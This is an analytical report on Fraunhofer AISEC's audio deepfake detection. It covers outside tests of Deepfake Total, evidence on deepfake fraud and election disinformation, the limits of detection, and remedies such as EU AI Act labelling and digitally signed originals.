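The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle ran a small outside test in August 2025, which Julia Bayer and Anna Schild describe in *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*. The ten samples were in several languages, and each was entirely synthetic, entirely real or a mix of the two. Deepfake Total got seven right and one wrong, with two inconclusive. A tool from the US company Hiya got four right and three wrong, with three inconclusive. A third tool, DeepFake-O-Meter, offers six audio models, and their scores for the same clip sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%.

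Seven out of ten correct is a respectable result on mixed material, but ten samples are too few to measure accuracy. Even if they were chosen at random, the tool's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. DW also discloses that Fraunhofer is a long-standing research partner, so the test was not fully independent. No larger outside test of the site seems to have been published.

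Bayer and Schild also found practical problems. The site analyses at most 120 seconds of a recording, and the user has to choose which part. Its main display shows one overall percentage, which can hide a short fake passage in an otherwise real recording. A graph of the score over time can reveal such a passage, but users need an extra click to open it. According to the site, suspicious files are automatically shared with the security community, but DW found no clear information about what happens to users' data. That could matter to a journalist with a confidential recording or a company checking a private call.

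### Little published work on video

Müller said in DW's *Fact check* (2024) that audio fakes are harder to recognise than video fakes because a video also has a picture, which has to match the sound. Fraunhofer AISEC says that AI systems "reliably expose manipulated audio and video" and offers its customers help with both.

AISEC's published evidence is almost entirely about audio. All six papers available for download on its deepfake page concern speech, and its separate publication list is titled *Research in Audio Deepfake Detection*. Müller's CV also lists audio as his specialty. AISEC may have good video detectors that it uses for customers, but it has not published error rates that would let outsiders judge them.

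Other Fraunhofer institutes work on pictures and video, and their results are easily mistaken for AISEC's. Fraunhofer's *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences* describes a detector for video calls from Fraunhofer SIT and a research centre in Heilbronn. Its developers have to deal with compression, which removes many of the traces earlier detectors relied on, and with blurred backgrounds and changing light, which could set off false alarms. Fraunhofer IOSB developed RealorRender, a tool for still images described in Fraunhofer's *Reliably Detecting and Clearly Explaining Deepfake Images* (2026).

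## What Eckert and her institute say in public about fraud, elections and the limits of detection

Most of AISEC's public statements about deepfakes come from Müller or appear unsigned on the institute's website. Statements by Eckert herself are hard to find, and there is no known newspaper or radio interview in which she discusses deepfakes.

### Eckert's own statements

Eckert's clearest statement is in a June 2025 paper on generative AI and cybersecurity by the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat (2025), a seven-member group that advises Germany's National Cyber Security Council. The group names her as the main author, though the paper gives the views of all seven members.

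The group warns that attackers can use generative AI and publicly available data to make deepfakes and automate large phishing campaigns, in which they pose as someone trustworthy to get passwords or money out of people. It also warns that generative AI can create and spread fake news and coordinated disinformation, which can shake public trust, manipulate opinion and so interfere in democratic processes. The group doesn't mention deepfakes in this second warning. Much disinformation is plain text, which a speech detector can't analyze.

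The paper does not discuss how to detect deepfakes, and none of its five recommendations to politicians is about detection. In one that would apply to detectors, the group asks for new ways to test and certify AI systems, including deliberate attacks on them, and for the checks to continue as the systems change. AISEC's experiment with re-recorded fakes was a test of this kind.

Eckert's other statements are more general. *Willkommen am Fraunhofer AISEC*, her foreword with Sigl to the institute's 2024 annual report, lists resilience to generative AI among the year's main topics, along with cloud certification and trustworthy microelectronics, but does not mention deepfakes. In February 2026 she told Akademie Aktuell that absolute security does not exist, as part of a general argument for resilient networks and infrastructure, such as backup systems for hospitals. A bank could apply the same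 principle to cloned voices by assuming that some will go undetected and limiting what callers can do when identified by voice alone, though Eckert did not make that connection herself.

### Fraud

Fraunhofer AISEC illustrates the danger to companies with the case of a British energy firm. In 2019 its chief executive transferred a six-figure sum after fraudsters used a cloned voice of the German parent company's head to order the payment. AISEC cites a Forbes report and did not investigate the case itself. Deutsche Bank's *Deepfakes*, an advice page for customers, puts the loss at €220,000.

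One case cannot show how common such fraud is. This fraud was possible because a single person could send a large sum when a familiar voice asked for it. Requiring a second employee to approve the payment, or a call back to the parent company on a known number before paying, could have stopped the fraud without any detector. Either rule would also have worked against a human impersonator.

AISEC says private individuals are also at risk, since a fraudster could use a cloned voice to enter into contracts in their name. The institute adds that the fraudster would need enough audio or video of the victim. This requirement offers little protection now that a few seconds of speech are enough.

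The best recent German figures come from a survey by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. Its *Cyberkriminelle täuschen häufiger mit Deepfakes* (2026), published on 26 October, reports that one person in eleven has fallen victim online to AI-generated videos, photos or voice messages, and that cybercrime of any kind affected 64% of internet users within twelve months. If both figures cover the same people and the same period, an AI fake had deceived about one in seven of those affected. Elektronikpraxis' *Deepfakes werden bei Cyberkriminellen immer beliebter* (2026) reports from the same survey that deepfake scams are increasing strongly, but that most victims still fall for older methods.

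The warnings about fraud are therefore justified, but the one-in-eleven figure is rough. It covers photos and videos as well as voices, so it does not show how many people a cloned voice has deceived. Victims who never noticed a fake cannot report it, and others may blame AI for an ordinary trick. Police statistics would not give a reliable count either, because only about a fifth of people affected by cybercrime go to the police.

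Fraunhofer reports more than 1,200 cases of video fraud in Singapore in January 2026, compared with 43 a year earlier. It also quotes Entrust, which analysed over a billion cases worldwide and concluded that identity fraud has become an organised global industry. Entrust sells identity checks, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously. Bitkom's members include security companies, and AISEC sells tests and training. Their figures may still be right, but independent counts would be more convincing.

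Criminals reached most of the victims in the survey by older means, so even a perfect deepfake detector would not have helped them. Simple precautions, such as refusing to pay under time pressure, help against both old and new methods. AISEC similarly advises employees to be wary of an unexpected call from a manager who wants money sent to an unknown account.

### Elections and public trust

AISEC warns that forgers can make leading politicians appear to say virtually anything, with convincing sound and pictures, because so many recordings of them exist. The institute uses one such forgery, a fake recording of Starmer, to demonstrate Deepfake Total. On its newer web page, *GenAI*, it warns more broadly that automated disinformation undermines social trust and democratic processes.

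In slides for a workshop in Brandenburg, Pawelec (2025), a researcher at the International Centre for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities in Tübingen, describes fake profiles of female supporters of the AfD, a far-right party, that appeared in January 2025 during the German election campaign. The women did not exist, and their AI-generated pictures and videos advertised the party and attacked other parties, the media and public institutions.

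Such profiles are harder to expose than an invented speech by a politician, because a person who does not exist cannot deny a statement and has no genuine recordings for a journalist to compare. A detector built around the voices of particular politicians would not help either, and a speech detector cannot examine a photograph.

Pawelec says that deepfakes could distort elections, but that the effect of any single one can hardly be traced empirically. Researchers would have to know who saw the fake and how those people would otherwise have voted. Most voters also see a lot of other campaign material, and few can say exactly what changed their mind.

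She also cites a German survey from September 2025 in which 15% of respondents said they had believed a deepfake at some point. Of those, 15% said it had led them to a misguided voting decision, which is about 2% of all respondents. That share could matter in a close election if it were accurate, but it is a weak basis for any estimate. People who still believe a fake would not have counted themselves, and others may blame a deepfake for a vote they regret for other reasons. The two percentages also don't show which parties gained or lost, and votes that moved in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

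The evidence therefore supports the claim that people use AI fakes in German campaigns, but it neither establishes nor rules out that the fakes have changed an election result.

A fake can also contribute to a loss of trust without changing anyone's vote. Shortly before the state elections in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin in September 2026, Benjamin Shultz of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation warned of a further loss of trust in politics, according to *Experten warnen vor Deepfakes im Wahlkampf* (2026). His warning was a forecast. AISEC's listening game suggests a loss of trust in real recordings but does not prove it.

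One of AISEC's remedies is for users to scrutinise media more and check whether politicians' speeches are authentic. This is sensible advice for a suspicious clip, but if people become more suspicious of real recordings, it could add to their distrust. That would help politicians dismiss genuine, embarrassing recordings as deepfakes. Good training would also have to teach people to recognise real recordings.

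AISEC's introduction to deepfakes also leaves out an important danger, since it does not mention sexual images. *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (Madeira and Albrecht, 2025), a technology assessment, covers sexualised violence, revenge pornography and the defamation of private individuals alongside politics. A detector would be of limited help to the victims, because a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake.

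### An arms race with the forgers

Müller spoke on 5 November 2024 at a public event in Munich on AI and disinformation, which acatech organised with the city's adult education centre and a newspaper group. According to acatech's *New dialog forum for Munich* (2024), he showed how forgery tools build a complete voice profile from short recordings and named ElevenLabs and FakeYou as popular, freely accessible programs. He called for more media literacy, tools for detecting deepfakes and ways of signing genuine recordings, all of which he said must keep pace with the technology. He also said that cloned voices can help people who can no longer speak clearly after a stroke.

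At the same event, visitors tried to pick out AI-generated photos by looking at fingers, the symmetry of eyes and the tips of hair. The experts expected these faults to disappear soon, perhaps within weeks or months, so training people to look for them helps only for a short time. Asking who published a picture and whether a reliable source confirms it remains useful however good the fakes become. But this takes time, and some visitors doubted that anyone could check all the information they come across.

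acatech describes the contest between forgers and IT security as an arms race. Antivirus software has been in one for decades, and it makes a useful comparison. The makers of antivirus programs study new malicious software and update their products, and attackers then change their software to get past the update. No program catches everything, yet most companies still use one because it stops the crude attacks and forces attackers to put more work into the rest.

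Eckert's group hopes for something similar in cybersecurity as a whole, writing that AI-based defences could, in the medium to long term, make effective attacks cost more than they bring in. Deepfake detectors could help if they forced fraudsters to buy better tools or spend longer on each fake.

For now, detectors appear to be easy to evade. Re-recording a fake often defeated AISEC's best detector, and it takes only a few minutes and ordinary equipment. The comparison with antivirus software is also imperfect. Antivirus software can recognise exact copies of a known malicious file with almost no false alarms, but a voice cloner produces a new recording every time, so a deepfake detector has to judge each one by its general features and is sometimes wrong.

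A forger could also use the free checking site Deepfake Total to test a fake, changing it and uploading it again until the score looked harmless. AISEC has some protection against this because the site shares suspicious files with other security researchers, so a forger who tests a fake there may expose it before using it. Nobody has published evidence on how often this happens.

AISEC says little about these limits in its introduction to deepfakes. It claims that AI can "reliably" expose manipulated recordings, which goes further than Müller's results support. But it does not present detection as sufficient, and also recommends rules for labelling, penalties and a way to trace originals.

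### Labels, penalties and signed originals

Fraunhofer AISEC recommends that people who publish deepfakes label them, and suggests legal penalties for the concealed use of AI. European law now contains both. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Works that are obviously artistic, satirical or fictional need only a notice that does not spoil the work, and there is an exception for law enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The article also requires companies that supply the generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form.

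The disclosure duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, so lawyers could argue about whether the duty would cover the invented AfD supporters of 2025 today. The rule for suppliers would still cover the generated pictures.

Labelling will probably work best with those who have a reputation to lose, such as advertisers, broadcasters and political parties. A fraudster who imitates a company director is already committing a crime and will not announce that the voice is artificial. Fraudsters can also avoid machine-readable marks, because free open-source programs for making fakes are available, as AISEC points out, and a user can alter one so that it leaves no mark. A missing label is therefore no evidence that a recording is real. People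 who get used to labels may even trust unlabelled fakes more.

A publisher can prove where a genuine recording came from by signing it digitally. Software calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file, and the publisher signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature belongs to the publisher and that the file has not changed since. This works however good fakes become, because it does not depend on finding audible or visible traces of forgery.

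In a project called VeNIM, AISEC is developing a system to verify the origin and integrity of audio, images, video and text, according to its generative AI page. The work is on behalf of the Agentur für Innovation in der Cybersicherheit, a state-owned company that funds security research. Basic questions about the system's design and requirements are still open.

Signatures would be most useful for official material. A newsroom could check whether a video came from a ministry, and a bank could check whether a recorded announcement was its own. But a signature proves only who signed a file, not that its content is true. Editors also cut many recordings and platforms compress them before they reach the audience, so the system has to record permitted changes or the signature will no longer match.

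The hardest case is a recording that nobody would expect to be signed. Someone who invents a private remark by a politician can claim that a guest secretly recorded it at a dinner. Neither the politician's signed speeches nor the missing signature disproves that. Ordinary phone calls aren't signed either, so signed originals would not have helped the British energy firm.
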